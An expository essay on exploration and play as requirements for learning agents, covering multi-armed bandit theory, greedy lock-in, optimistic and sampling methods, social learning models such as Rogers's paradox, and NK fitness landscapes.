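# Exploration and Play as Requirements for Intelligent Agents

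## What exploration, play and survival mean for a learning agent

In the study of learning, exploration means acting to find out what actions do, while giving up some immediate reward. Exploitation means choosing the action that looks best on present knowledge. An animal or machine that learns from its own experience has to divide its time between the two, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), animal behaviour and child psychology have studied how it should do so. Much of their work bears on the claim that an agent which never explores cannot survive or succeed in an environment it does not know. A stronger form of the claim is that play is also required.

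### The agent and its environment

Suppose an animal gets five rations of food a day from a berry patch. Each morning it can return to the patch or cross a ridge to a hollow it has never entered. A robot with one known charging point in an unmapped building faces the same choice.

The animal is the agent, and the environment is everything it acts on and observes: the patch, the ridge, the hollow, the weather. The rations are its reward, the quantity that a learning agent tries to accumulate. Its policy is the rule by which it picks actions from what it has observed, for instance "go to the patch every morning". Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, give the usual formal version, which comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an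 observation, its policy assigns a probability to each possible action, the agent acts, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, the discount factor, is at most 1. A low γ makes tomorrow's food count for little, which weakens the case for spending today on finding out.

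Some invented numbers show what exploration can buy. Suppose that hollows of this kind hold eight rations a day with probability one quarter and nothing at all with probability three quarters. On average the hollow is worth two rations a day, well below the patch's five, so a greedy learner (one that always exploits and never explores on purpose) will never go there. But a visit also brings information, and the animal can use it afterwards. If it spends one day in the hollow and from then on keeps to whichever place is better, over T days it can expect

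¼ × 8T + ¾ × 5(T − 1) = 5.75T − 3.75

rations, against 5T for staying at the patch. Exploring comes out ahead once the animal has more than five days to live. Over thirty days it gains 18.75 rations. If the hollow is in fact rich, the greedy learner forgoes three rations every day without ever finding out. Its regret is the running total of that loss, by comparison with a reference policy, usually the best one.

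The calculation leaves out danger. An irreversible error is a mistake whose harm no later action can repair, and death is the clearest example. If the first trip over the ridge kills the animal with probability q, its expected total falls to (1 − q)(5.75T − 3.75), and over thirty days the trip is not worth taking if q exceeds one in nine. A longer life raises that threshold only slightly, to about 13 per cent for an animal with unlimited time.

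Survival also sets a minimum reward that an agent must obtain. If the animal starves on fewer than three rations a day, a poor choice that still leaves it with three only means less food, but one that leaves it with two means starvation. For software, survival can mean little more than staying in use. Jiang and colleagues warn that systems deployed among real users must keep exploring and training on new data or risk "fading into irrelevance".

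In evolutionary biology, a fitness landscape is a map of possible behaviours or designs, with similar ones placed near each other and height showing how well each one does. The animal's morning habit is one point on such a map, and small variations, such as setting out earlier or taking the left-hand path, are close to it. If all of these do worse, the habit is a local optimum, which means it is better than its near neighbours but not necessarily the best available. Going to the hollow may be a higher peak, but the ground between is low because going halfway up the ridge uses energy and yields no food. A learner that accepts only small improvements will therefore keep its habit. One version of the claim about exploration is that an agent learns the shape of this landscape by briefly trying many different options before settling on any.

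### Play

Play is harder to define than exploration, because observers tend to see it in animals that resemble themselves. As Pellis and Pellis, in *Play Behavior*, point out, almost anyone would call the harmless scuffles of two puppies play, while researchers have withheld the word from young cockroaches whose mock contests have much the same properties. Burghardt (2010), in *The Comparative Reach of Play and Brain*, offers five criteria to replace this kind of judgement. A behaviour counts as play only if it meets all five, each in at least one respect:

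1. The behaviour is not fully functional in the form or setting in which it appears. Some part of it contributes nothing to current survival.
2. It is spontaneous, voluntary, pleasurable or done for its own sake.
3. It differs from the serious version in form or timing: it may be incomplete, exaggerated, awkward or early.
4. The animal repeats it, in a similar but not rigid form, during at least part of its development.
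5. The animal begins it when healthy, adequately fed and free from serious stress, and when no strong need to feed, mate or escape competes with it.

Burghardt's examples of play extend well beyond mammals. A young Komodo dragon at the National Zoo in Washington grabbed old shoes and drink cans and shook them as a dog shakes a slipper, without trying to eat them. Pleasure is only one of several ways to meet his second criterion, because it is hard to establish what a turtle or a fish enjoys.

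Pellis and Pellis find two of the criteria hard to apply. Adults of some species play in ways that bring them immediate benefits, so "not fully functional" is a matter of degree. Mild stress can also encourage play, so it is unclear how relaxed an animal must be to meet the criteria. They still regard the list as a good starting point, partly because it gives researchers an objective way to tell play from exploration.

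Exploration is for gaining information, whereas play need not yield any. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* distinguishes them by how an animal treats an object: it explores to find out what the object allows it to do, and plays by making use of those possibilities. An agent that explores well gets its information with little effort, but in *Not Playing by the Rules*, Chu and Schulz (2023) found that four- and five-year-olds put needless effort into play, though they acted efficiently when they had a practical goal. On Chu and Schulz's account, the children were setting themselves new problems and pursuing them, rather than behaving at random. An animal can also explore under pressure. A starving animal that crosses the ridge is exploring, but by the fifth criterion it is not playing. In practice the two overlap, and a young animal with a strange object in its mouth may well be doing both.

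An argument for exploration therefore does not show that an agent needs play. Burghardt's theory is that animals play when they have resources to spare, such as energy, safety and time under a parent's care, and he warns that play may have no single function and perhaps none at all. He groups play by its consequences. Some comes from boredom or excess energy and has no necessary lasting effect, some keeps the body and senses in condition, and some may be crucial for developing skills. Only the last kind could be a requirement, and Burghardt says nobody yet knows which play belongs in which group. His criteria for play also have to be adapted for software, because a program has no hunger or fear. The nearest equivalent to play is varied activity that no assigned task requires, at a time when failure does little harm.

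### The argument for exploration

The case for calling exploration a requirement has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The environment is partly unknown to the agent.
2. Only action reveals some of what is unknown.
3. An agent that acts on present knowledge alone can remain at a local optimum.
4. Environments change, so knowledge that was once sound goes out of date.
5. Therefore an agent that never explores will in time do badly or die.

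Jiang and colleagues apply this argument to AI and extend it from reinforcement learning to every learning system. Even in supervised learning, where a model takes no actions and learns to match inputs to outputs from a fixed set of examples, someone has to choose the examples. They argue that any fixed dataset is incomplete, because there is no end to the facts about the world, and that it becomes outdated as the world changes. A simulator has the same defects. A reinforcement learner can explore all of it and never meet a situation that its designers left out. They therefore use "exploration" to mean any search for informative training data, whether inside a simulator or beyond it.

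Their account of how a learner gets stuck is the most useful part of the paper for the third premise. They imagine a virtual assistant that shops on the web and happens to find good deals on Amazon. Because it does well there it goes back more often, so most of the new data it gathers consists of Amazon's pages. Retraining on those data makes it better at using Amazon, which raises its reward there and strengthens the preference, until it visits no other shop, although others may be much cheaper. In symbols, the process comes to rest at model settings θ* for which

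θ* = arg min over θ of E[L(Z, θ)], with the data Z drawn from D(θ*).

Here L measures the model's error and D(θ*) is the distribution of data that arises when a model with settings θ* is in use. At such a point the model is already the best possible one for the data its own behaviour produces, so retraining changes nothing. Jiang and colleagues add that a learner that has found the best solution overall is also at such a point. So a learner cannot tell whether it has succeeded or is stuck just from the fact that learning has stopped.

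The premises do not fully support the conclusion, because the third is that an agent *can* remain at a local optimum, while the conclusion is that it *will* do badly. A greedy learner may begin at the best option by luck, or an accident may lead it to try something new. Designers often arrange such accidents. Jiang and colleagues mention the simple method of having an agent occasionally take a random action, which already counts as exploration. Exploration also helps only if the environment contains something the agent can learn. An agent learns nothing from a fixed challenge that it can already meet and little from one far beyond its abilities, so in either case it gives up reward by exploring and gains almost nothing.

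Jiang and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that "increasingly general intelligence" arises if and only if it is sustained by open-ended exploration, a search that keeps finding new problems without a fixed final goal. This claim depends largely on their definition of an increasingly general system as one that keeps improving across more tasks without falling behind on the others. A system that has stopped encountering anything new could hardly do that. They argue for a direction of research and report no experiment of their own, so their case for exploration rests on the reasoning above and on earlier work.

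### Four senses of "required"

How much the argument proves depends on what "required" means, and people who disagree about exploration are often using the word differently.

Calling exploration a requirement can mean that an agent cannot survive without it. In this sense, the animal at the berry patch does not need to explore while the patch keeps giving five rations and it needs only three. It needs to explore when the patch fails and no inborn habit leads it to food elsewhere. The survival claim therefore depends heavily on whether the environment changes, and how fast it does so compared with the agent's lifetime. For example, an animal that lives for thirty days in a wood where patches last ten years can safely ignore the hollow.

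A more modest claim is that an agent must explore to reach the best outcome. This applies even in an unchanging environment if there is a better option that the agent has not tried and would not try given what it knows. A greedy learner may start on the best option by luck, so the defensible claim is that without exploration, an agent cannot reliably reach the best outcome across the many environments it might face.

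The requirement to explore may also apply to a population rather than to each individual in it. Jiang and colleagues count genetic mutation as exploration because mutations produce new bodies and behaviours, some of which improve an organism's chances. No single organism has to explore for that to work. If one animal in twenty crosses the ridge, the rest can benefit by following it, or its offspring can inherit the habit. A scout that dies in the hollow has made an irreversible error, but the group has lost only one member and may have learned to avoid the place.

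Either the agent or the people who train it can do the exploring. Jiang and colleagues distinguish two ways of gathering new data. In offline collection, a separate process gathers the data. For example, if a virtual assistant is weak on song lyrics, its designers send out a web crawler to collect lyrics or add the missing situations to its simulator. In online collection, the data come from the assistant's interactions with users. An assistant trained entirely on data collected offline might never take an exploratory action, but its abilities would still depend on exploration by other people. Offline collection is expensive, though, and carries over the biases of the people who direct it. Online collection tends to reinforce the model's existing biases unless the system deliberately seeks out the cases most likely to prove it wrong.

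## Proofs and models of learners that stop exploring

How often a greedy learner stays at a local optimum, and how much it then loses, depends on the problem. Mathematicians have worked this out most fully for the multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines. The learner has a fixed set of options, or arms, and each gives rewards at a rate the learner does not know. In every round, it picks one option and sees only that option's reward.

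### A greedy learner with two options

Suppose that option A succeeds 50 per cent of the time and option B 60 per cent. A success is worth 1 and a failure 0. A greedy learner tries each option once, then always picks the one with the higher average so far. The probability that A succeeds on its first trial and B fails is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. In that case, B's average is 0, and A's can fall but never reach 0 because A has already succeeded once, so the learner never tries B again. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, describe getting stuck in this way as the classic example of greedy failure.

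Each round spent on A instead of B yields 0.1 fewer successes on average, so the learner's expected regret grows by at least 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 a round. That comes to at least 200 after 10,000 rounds and 20,000 after a million. The actual regret is higher because the learner can also lock in to A later. If both first trials fail and the learner breaks ties at random, it settles permanently on whichever option succeeds first, which is A with probability 5/11. This alone raises the probability of lock-in from 0.2 to about 0.29.

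Individual learners' losses vary widely around these averages. A learner that settles on B at once loses almost nothing, while one that settles on A loses about 1,000 in 10,000 rounds. More experience does not help the unlucky learner because all its new data are about A, just as the shopping assistant's new data all came from Amazon.

The problem also affects learners that judge an option on more than one trial. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first general results on the failure of greedy learning in bandits. Its proofs cover a wide range of short-sighted learners. These learners may estimate an option's value optimistically or pessimistically, within a confidence interval, but they never choose an option to learn from it.

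### Why the best learner keeps exploring

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, established how little regret a good learner can have. By a good learner they meant one whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T, the number of rounds, whatever the success rates turn out to be. This condition rules out a learner that picks B every time by default. Such a learner has no regret here, but it would do badly if A were better. For a good learner with two options, regret in the long run is at least

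(q − p) / D(p, q) × ln T, where D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Here p is the success rate of the worse option and q that of the better one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, measures how much each trial of an option with rate p counts against the hypothesis that its rate is q. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.6, D is about 0.0204 and the bound is 4.9 ln T. After 10,000 rounds the bound is about 45, compared with at least 200 for the greedy learner. The bound describes the long run, so 45 is only a guide to what is possible in 10,000 rounds.

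The logarithm comes from the risk of giving up on an option too early. Suppose the learner has tried A n times and it has succeeded about half the time. An option whose real rate was slightly above 0.6 would produce a record that poor with probability roughly e^(−0.0204n). If the learner dropped A at that point and A was the better option, the learner would lose a little in every later round, so its expected loss from this mistake is proportional to T × e^(−0.0204n). To keep this loss from growing with T, n has to be at least ln T / 0.0204, or about 49 ln T.

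So the learner needs about 450 trials of A in the first 10,000 rounds. Their frequency falls from about one round in 20 near round 1,000 to one in 200 near round 10,000. The learner can never safely stop trying A unless it knows when the rounds will end. In that case, it can stop some time before the end, when too few rounds remain for new information to make up for the reward lost in getting it.

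### Optimism and Thompson sampling

One way to keep exploring at a falling rate is to give little-known options the benefit of the doubt. The best-known method of this kind is the upper confidence bound rule, or UCB. In the version that Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*, set out, the learner tries each option once. At every later round t it gives each option a score,

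average reward so far + √(2 ln f(t) / n), with f(t) = 1 + t(ln t)²,

where n is the number of times it has tried that option, and it picks the option with the highest score. The square root is a bonus for ignorance. It shrinks as the learner tries an option and slowly grows while the learner leaves that option alone.

This rule prevents the lock-in described above. Suppose again that A succeeds on its first trial and B fails. At round 3 the scores are 2.75 for A and 1.75 for B, so the learner tries A again. If A now fails, its score at round 4 is 1.97 against 2.08 for B, and the learner goes back to B. Even if A keeps succeeding, the learner returns to B by round 6.

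The size of the bonus strongly affects regret. Bayati and colleagues' version allows for rewards that vary more than successes and failures do, and its long-run regret in the two-option example is about 20 ln T. That is 184 after 10,000 rounds, only slightly better than the greedy learner's 200, but after a million rounds it is 276, compared with the greedy learner's 20,000. When every reward is 0 or 1, the learner can safely halve the bonus, which reduces its long-run regret to about 5 ln T, very close to the Lai–Robbins bound.

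Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, relies on random draws in place of a bonus:

1. For each option, the learner keeps a probability distribution over its possible success rates. Before any trials, it treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely.
2. It draws one rate at random from each distribution.
3. It picks the option with the highest draw.
4. It updates that option's distribution with the result and returns to step 2.

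After s successes and f failures, the probability density of a rate x is proportional to x^s(1 − x)^f. After the same unlucky start, the density is 2x for A and 2(1 − x) for B, so the sampling learner draws a higher rate for B, and chooses it, with probability one in six. A greedy learner would never choose B at this point. As results accumulate, the draws cluster around the true rates, and the sampling learner picks the worse option less and less often. For success-or-failure rewards, its long-run regret matches the Lai–Robbins bound.

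### The combination lock

In a bandit problem, a choice does not affect which options come next. Many environments give a reward only after a long sequence of correct actions, and in these, how an agent explores can matter as much as how much it explores.

Suppose a lock has 20 steps, with two buttons at each step. The right button moves the agent to the next step, the wrong one sends it back to the start, and the only reward comes after the twentieth correct press. An agent that presses at random succeeds in one attempt out of 2²⁰, or about one in a million. An agent that mixes some random actions into greedy behaviour can do far worse. If the wrong button gives a small reward each time, and the agent presses whichever button looks best except for one press in ten, which it makes at random, it presses the right button only 5 per cent of the time. Its chance of making 20 correct presses in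 a row is then about one in 10²⁶.

An agent that directs its exploration can open the lock in at most 21 attempts. It has to recognise which step it has reached, remember which button failed there and prefer an untried button to one it knows leads back to the start. Each step then causes at most one failed attempt. A failure at step k takes k presses and the successful attempt takes n, so a lock with n steps takes at most n(n + 1)/2 + n presses, or 230 when n is 20. Random pressing takes about 2.1 million presses on average for the same 20-step lock.

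R-MAX, Brafman and Tennenholtz's 2002 algorithm, applies the same idea to environments in general. It treats every action it has not tried often enough as if it led to the highest possible reward, and it needs time polynomial in the number of situations and actions. Other designers reward the agent for novelty, which can have a similar effect.

Directed exploration works here because the agent can see its progress. If it found out only at the end whether all 20 presses were right, it could do no better than try the combinations without repeating any, which would take about 524,000 attempts on average. It also helps that a wrong press only wastes time. If a wrong press destroyed the lock, an agent that tried every button would almost certainly fail.

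### Greedy learners that succeed

Exploration can harm other people. A doctor who gives a patient the treatment that looks second best, to learn more about it, may be acting unethically. For this reason Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, looked for conditions under which a greedy learner does as well as one that explores. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees some features before each choice, such as a patient's age and test results. Bastani and colleagues assume that the reward from each treatment is a weighted sum of these features plus noise. The greedy learner estimates the weights from past patients and gives the next patient the treatment with the highest predicted reward.

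Differences between patients can then take the place of deliberate exploration. A treatment that looks worse for most patients may still look better for some, and their results show whether the estimate was right. The exact condition, covariate diversity, is that some positive number λ₀ satisfies

λ_min( E[XXᵀ · 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0}] ) ≥ λ₀ for every direction u.

X is the list of a patient's features, λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix, and the term 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} counts only patients on one side of a dividing line. With two treatments, a greedy learner always divides its patients along such a line. The condition guarantees that both groups contain a minimum share of patients and that features vary in every direction within each group. The learner's estimates therefore converge on the true weights, and its regret grows in proportion to ln T, the best possible rate in this setting.

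Bastani and colleagues simulated 1,000 random problems with two options and 10,000 rounds each. The greedy learner had the lowest regret while covariate diversity held, but this condition is easy to break. When they added a constant to the features, which allows one option to be better or worse for everybody, the greedy learner's regret grew in proportion to time. With the constant, the learner can wrongly conclude that a treatment is bad for all patients and stop collecting data on it.

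Their remedy, Greedy-First, starts out greedy and checks whether each option is still getting enough varied data. It switches to an exploring method only if the check fails. In the simulations without covariate diversity, it switched in 69 of 1,000 runs when the other methods had correct prior information, and in 139 when they did not. It had the lowest regret in both cases, because in most runs the greedy learner happened to do well and exploration would have been wasted. Hao, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *Adaptive Exploration in Linear Contextual Bandit*, designed a method that also detects favourable contexts and then acts mostly greedily. They also point out that optimistic methods are not the best in the long run for such problems.

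Greedy learning does better on real data than the theory might suggest. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison by Bietti and colleagues on 524 public datasets, in which the greedy learner beat a wide range of other methods on more than 400. In their own tests on four medical datasets, it was among the best on two and got stuck on one. The fourth concerned warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose differs between patients. The greedy learner did best on it despite never giving anyone the high dose, because few patients needed that dose and the scoring counted every wrong dose as an equal loss, even though a patient given the wrong dose, unlike the learner, may not get another chance. Bastani and colleagues note that the greedy learner would do poorly if mistakes with high-dose patients counted for more.

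A large number of options can also make deliberate exploration unnecessary. Bayati and colleagues studied problems with at least √T options, where T is the number of rounds, so 10,000 rounds would require at least 100 options. UCB does badly on these problems because it keeps testing options that are plainly not the best. In simulations, the learner with the lowest regret picked a random subset of the options, tried each once, and was greedy from then on.

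Such a learner does well because it does not need the best option when many others are nearly as good. If its current option does poorly, that option's average drops below another's and the learner switches. It abandons a good option only if early bad luck drags the average down. Bayati and colleagues prove that, for success-or-failure rewards, the average of an option close to the best possible has at least a 20 per cent chance of never falling below a slightly lower threshold. With 30 such options, the chance that all fall below it is at most about one in a thousand.

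This argument depends on good options being common. Bayati and colleagues assume that the chance that a random option is within ε of the best possible reward is roughly proportional to ε. In one of their simulations, greedy learning performed much worse when they reduced the number of options from 300 to eight. In *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Jedor and Louëdec (2021) reach similar conclusions about large sets of options and add that the greedy learner's theoretical disadvantage is smaller over short periods. Similarly, the animal at the berry patch gained nothing from crossing the ridge if it had only a few days to live.

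These results are weaker evidence against exploration than they seem, because the learner tries every option in its set once before it becomes greedy. With a hundred options, that is a broad, shallow search. Bayati and colleagues show that, in such an environment, the learner can do without deliberate exploration after this initial search.

Slivkins and colleagues give a general test for when greedy learning fails. It depends on whether the problem contains a decoy, a false account of the rewards that the learner cannot rule out by repeating its favourite option. In the two-option example the truth is that A pays 0.5 and B pays 0.6. A decoy is the belief that A pays 0.5 and B pays 0.4. No number of trials of A can separate the two. In symbols, a possible reward function g is a decoy for the true function f if

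g(a) = f(a) < f(a*),

where a is the best option according to g and a* is the option that is really best.

Slivkins and colleagues prove that if a decoy exists, a greedy learner that starts with one trial of each option has some chance of choosing the decoy option forever, so its expected regret grows in proportion to time. If there is no decoy, its regret grows no faster than the logarithm of time. For example, a learner that knows in advance that the success rates of A and B add up to 1.1 can work out that B's is 0.6 once it learns that A's is 0.5, so there is no decoy. The full result applies when the set of possible reward functions is finite, and a partial version covers infinite sets.

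Slivkins and colleagues find decoys in almost all problems where rewards are a linear or polynomial function of an option's features, and in almost all problems where the learner knows only that similar options give similar rewards. Contextual problems have no decoys when rewards are linear and the contexts vary enough, which agrees with Bastani and colleagues. If the learner knows only that rewards change gradually, it usually faces decoys even with contexts.

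The theorem guarantees only a minimum probability of lock-in, which can be extremely small when there are many options or when the possible reward functions are hard to tell apart. It also applies to a fixed number of options and unlimited time, so it does not contradict the success of greedy learners that have many options and limited time.

Slivkins and colleagues also show that when no decoy exists, almost any reasonable learner succeeds. The problem is easy because the learner's ordinary choices already reveal what it needs to know. I take this to be the best reading of the exploration-free results as a whole. -->

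In all these bandit models, a bad choice reduces the learner's reward in one round, and the learner can still choose any option in the next. The guarantees do not apply to environments where a single trial can end the run.

### Copying as a substitute

An agent can also learn from other agents' trials. *Model 18*, a tutorial on the evolution of social learning, gives the example of wild mushrooms. Eating the ones a healthy neighbour eats is safer than sampling whatever grows in the woods. If copying is safer, exploration might seem unnecessary.

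Rogers (1988), in *Does biology constrain culture*, built a simple model that points to a limit. Some members of a population learn for themselves and the rest copy. An individual learner always finds the right behaviour, which is worth b, but spends a share c of that benefit on learning. A copier pays nothing, but its behaviour is right only if the environment has not changed and the agent it copied was right. If p is the share of copiers and u the chance that the environment changes in a generation, the fitness of each type is

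individual learner: 1 + b(1 − c)

copier: 1 + b(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u)).

The teaching notes *Does Culture Evolve?* use the values b = 1, c = 0.9 and u = 0.8, which give an individual learner a fitness of 1.1. A lone copier has a fitness of 1.2, but copiers' fitness falls as they become more common, reaching 1 when everyone copies. The two types do equally well when five-ninths of the population copy. Everyone then has a fitness of 1.1, the same as in a population with no copiers.

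This result, Rogers's paradox, means that copying can spare an individual the fitness it would lose by exploring without making the population any better off. Copiers also depend on someone else continuing to explore. In the model, an agent with the wrong behaviour misses out on b but keeps its basic fitness of 1, so no wrong choice is fatal.

*When does selection favor learning from the old?* found that the paradox persists in a population with several age groups. It also describes earlier work by Enquist and colleagues on "critical social learning", in which more selective copying changes the outcome. Critical learners copy first and explore for themselves only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. They outcompete both pure copiers and pure individual learners, and they still explore, though less than individual learners do.

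In *Why Copy Others?* (2010), Rendell, Boyd and colleagues tested a much wider range of strategies in a computer tournament. Entrants submitted rules for when a simulated agent should try something new, observe others or use a behaviour it already knew, in an environment where the value of each behaviour could change. Strategies that relied heavily on copying did best, although most theory at the time predicted that a mixture of copying and individual learning would win. Rendell, Boyd and colleagues later analysed the tournament again in *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge* and reported that the most successful strategies copied almost exclusively.

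Copying did so well partly because agents tended to use the best behaviour they knew. An observer therefore saw behaviours that others had already tested, whereas an agent that experimented got one at random. The tournament is strong evidence that an individual can thrive with very little exploration of its own, but not that a population can, since useful behaviours had to enter the population before anyone could copy them. Agents also died at a fixed rate regardless of what they tried, so a bad experiment could lose them time and reward but did not raise their risk of death.

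A group that relies on copying can get stuck just as a single greedy learner can. Banihashem and colleagues had online reviews in mind, where each customer buys what seems best based on earlier customers' experiences, and nobody has a reason to test a product that early customers disliked. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) likewise treats such a crowd as one greedy learner. It contrasts this with models where such failures cannot happen, essentially because each agent could eventually find the best option alone.

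Even agents that can explore may leave exploration to others. According to the review *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, economic models predict that people will explore less than would be best for the group when everyone can see the results. People did explore less in groups in several experiments, but the overall evidence is mixed.

Natural selection can also favour less exploration. *Social Learning and the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (Mintz and Fu, 2022) models a population in which each individual has a trait between 0 and 1. Successful traits spread through reproduction or imitation, and exploration shifts an individual's trait at random. Mintz and Fu then let the exploration rate itself evolve.

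In their first set of models, an individual's success depended on games it played with others. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting although both would do better by cooperating. Populations that explored more had higher average fitness in this game, because random changes kept some cooperation going. Selection still drove exploration down, since individuals that explored less stayed closer to the strategy that was best for them. In two other games, the exploration rate either fell or drifted without selection. A low rate of exploration can therefore evolve even when it leaves the population worse off.

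In the second set, the best trait moved back and forth over time. When it moved quickly, the optimal rate of exploration was close to zero because explorers could not keep up with it. The optimal rate was moderate when the trait moved slowly, and fell back towards zero as the change became slower still. Agents in this model explore without using past experience, and Mintz and Fu expect that agents that did use it would behave differently.

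Exploration rates in the moving-peak model are compared by the geometric mean of fitness, because growth multiplies from one generation to the next. A lineage that grows 50-fold twice ends up 2,500 times its original size, while one that grows 100-fold and then stays level ends up only 100 times larger, although its arithmetic mean is higher. A single generation with a fitness of zero would wipe out a lineage however well it had done before. Fitness in the model never reaches zero, so exploring can't wipe out a lineage in a single generation.

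## Sampling widely to learn the shape of a fitness landscape

In Bayati and colleagues' simulations, a greedy learner with many options did well because it first tried each option in its set once. Those options were unrelated, so trying one gave no information about the others. On a fitness landscape, similar options lie close together and often do about equally well, so an agent that briefly tries one option can also learn about similar ones it has not tried.

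This suggests a more ambitious thesis, that an agent can try many different options briefly to learn where the landscape is smooth, rugged or dangerous, and then choose well where to search for longer. In this form, the thesis combines results from evolutionary biology, computer science and decision theory, and does not come from any single author. Weinberger (1990), in *Correlated and Uncorrelated Fitness Landscapes and How to Tell the Difference*, came close to stating it, though he did not discuss danger. Because a complete map of a landscape would take far too much data, he proposed gathering "a moderate amount of data" and inferring the landscape's likely statistical properties, which he hoped would help people tune their search methods.

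### Wright's peaks and Kauffman's NK model

The geneticist Sewall Wright introduced fitness landscapes in 1932. Each point on the landscape is a combination of genes, and a population under strict natural selection stops at the nearest peak. Wright therefore asked whether species have some "trial and error mechanism on a grand scale" for exploring the surrounding landscape. He proposed that a species split into small groups can explore, because chance changes carry some of the groups across valleys. Coyne, Barton and Turelli (1997) challenged this theory in *A Critique of Sewall Wright's Shifting Balance Theory of Evolution*, and it remains unclear whether the mechanism operates in nature. Wright described the problem of local optima, but even if his mechanism works, the groups cross valleys by chance, without first learning the landscape's shape.

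Stuart Kauffman's NK model lets researchers adjust how rugged a landscape is. A design consists of N genes, each either 0 or 1. Each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and the states of K other genes, and the design's fitness is the average of the N contributions. The modeller draws the contributions at random once and then keeps them fixed. Bahçeci, Katila and Miikkulainen (2023), in *Evolving Strategies for Competitive Multi-Agent Search*, give an example with N = 3 and K = 2. Each gene's contribution depends on all three genes, which have eight possible combinations, so the model needs a table of 24 random numbers, three for each combination. The fitness of the design 010 is the average of its three numbers.

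When K is 0, each gene's better state doesn't depend on the other genes, so the landscape has a single peak. An agent can reach it by changing one gene at a time and keeping every improvement. When K is N − 1, changing any gene redraws all the contributions, so a design's fitness can't be used to predict its neighbours' fitness. Each design is a local optimum with probability 1/(N + 1), because it and its N neighbours are equally likely to be the fittest of the group. With 20 genes, about 50,000 of the 1,048,576 designs are local optima.

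For values of K in between, a short counting argument gives the correlation between neighbours. Suppose that one gene, chosen at random, changes. Any given contribution depends on K + 1 genes, so the change affects it with probability (K + 1)/N. An affected contribution takes a new random value, while an unaffected one stays as it was. On average, a share 1 − (K + 1)/N of the contributions carries over, and this share is the correlation:

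ρ(1) = 1 − (K + 1)/N.

With N = 20, the correlation after one change is 1 − 3/20 = 0.85 when K = 2 and 0 when K = 19. Neidhart, Szendro and Krug (2013), in *Exact Results for Amplitude Spectra of Fitness Landscapes*, give the formula for any number of changes and warn that some earlier publications contain incorrect versions. When K = 2, the correlation falls to 0.40 after five changes and 0.11 after ten, so a trial is informative about near neighbours but much less so about distant designs.

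An agent can estimate the correlation without knowing N or K. In Weinberger's method, the agent starts at a random design, changes one random gene at each step, records the fitness and compares each value with the next. With 100 separate pairs of neighbours, which take 200 trials, the standard error is about 0.03 if the true correlation is 0.85 and 0.1 if it is 0. The agent can therefore tell a fairly smooth landscape from a random one after 200 trials, even though there are more than a million possible designs.

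The correlation measured along a walk is an average over the whole landscape. Weinberger assumes that a walk has the same statistics wherever it begins. If one half of the landscape is smooth and the other rugged, the agent can't learn this from a single figure, though it is what the agent most needs to know. The correlation also doesn't determine the number of peaks. Neidhart and colleagues point out that it is the same whether a gene interacts with adjacent genes or with randomly chosen ones, although this choice affects how many peaks there are.

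The arrangement of the peaks also affects where an agent should search. According to the review *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*, Kauffman's simulations showed that the highest peaks lie close together when K is small, so an agent that finds a few good designs has reason to search near them. Chen and Tang (2025), in *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model*, studied large landscapes in which K is a fixed fraction of N. They proved that the number of nearly best designs that differ from each other in about half their genes grows exponentially with N. When these designs are close enough to the best, no path of equally good designs connects them. In such a landscape, finding one excellent design gives little indication of where the others are.

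Real landscapes seem to lie between these extremes. Neidhart and colleagues cite substantial experimental evidence that the landscapes biologists have measured are less rugged than one with unrelated fitness values. The thesis could therefore still hold in nature, at least over short distances.

### Exploratory landscape analysis

Engineers often need the best settings for a design whose behaviour they understand poorly, and they have many search methods to choose from. Trying several in turn takes a long time when each evaluation is slow. In *Exploratory Landscape Analysis* (2011), Mersmann, Bischl and colleagues proposed sampling the landscape first and using the results to choose a method.

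They spread the initial sample with a Latin hypercube design, which divides the range of each variable into equal slices and puts one point in every slice. The number of points grows in proportion to the number of variables. From the sample they compute 50 features in six classes:

| Class | Calculation | What it can indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Convexity | Take a random point between two sampled points and compare its value with a straight-line estimate; repeat 1,000 times | Whether the surface curves like a bowl |
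| Distribution of values | Measure the skew, flatness and number of peaks in the spread of results | Whether there may be several optima |
| Level sets | Divide the points into better and worse, then test how simple a boundary can separate them | Whether good regions are connected |
| Simple models | Fit linear and quadratic formulas to the sample | Whether one slope or bowl describes the landscape |
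| Local search | Start 50 short searches per variable and group the points where they end | The number of optima and the size of their basins |
| Curvature | Estimate slopes and curvature at 100 points per variable | Whether some directions are much steeper than others |

A basin is the set of starting points from which a local search reaches a particular optimum. Mersmann and colleagues estimate a basin's size by counting how many searches end at its optimum.

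A classifier then uses the features to predict broader properties, such as whether the landscape has one optimum or many. If a quadratic formula fits almost perfectly, for instance, a single local search will probably be enough. If the searches end at many different points but the good points cluster together, a method that combines information from several starting points makes more sense.

Three of the feature classes reuse the original sample, but the others need new evaluations. With ten variables, estimating the slopes takes 10,000 extra evaluations and estimating the full curvature takes 100,000. Mersmann and colleagues therefore looked for sets of features that gave accurate predictions with few evaluations.

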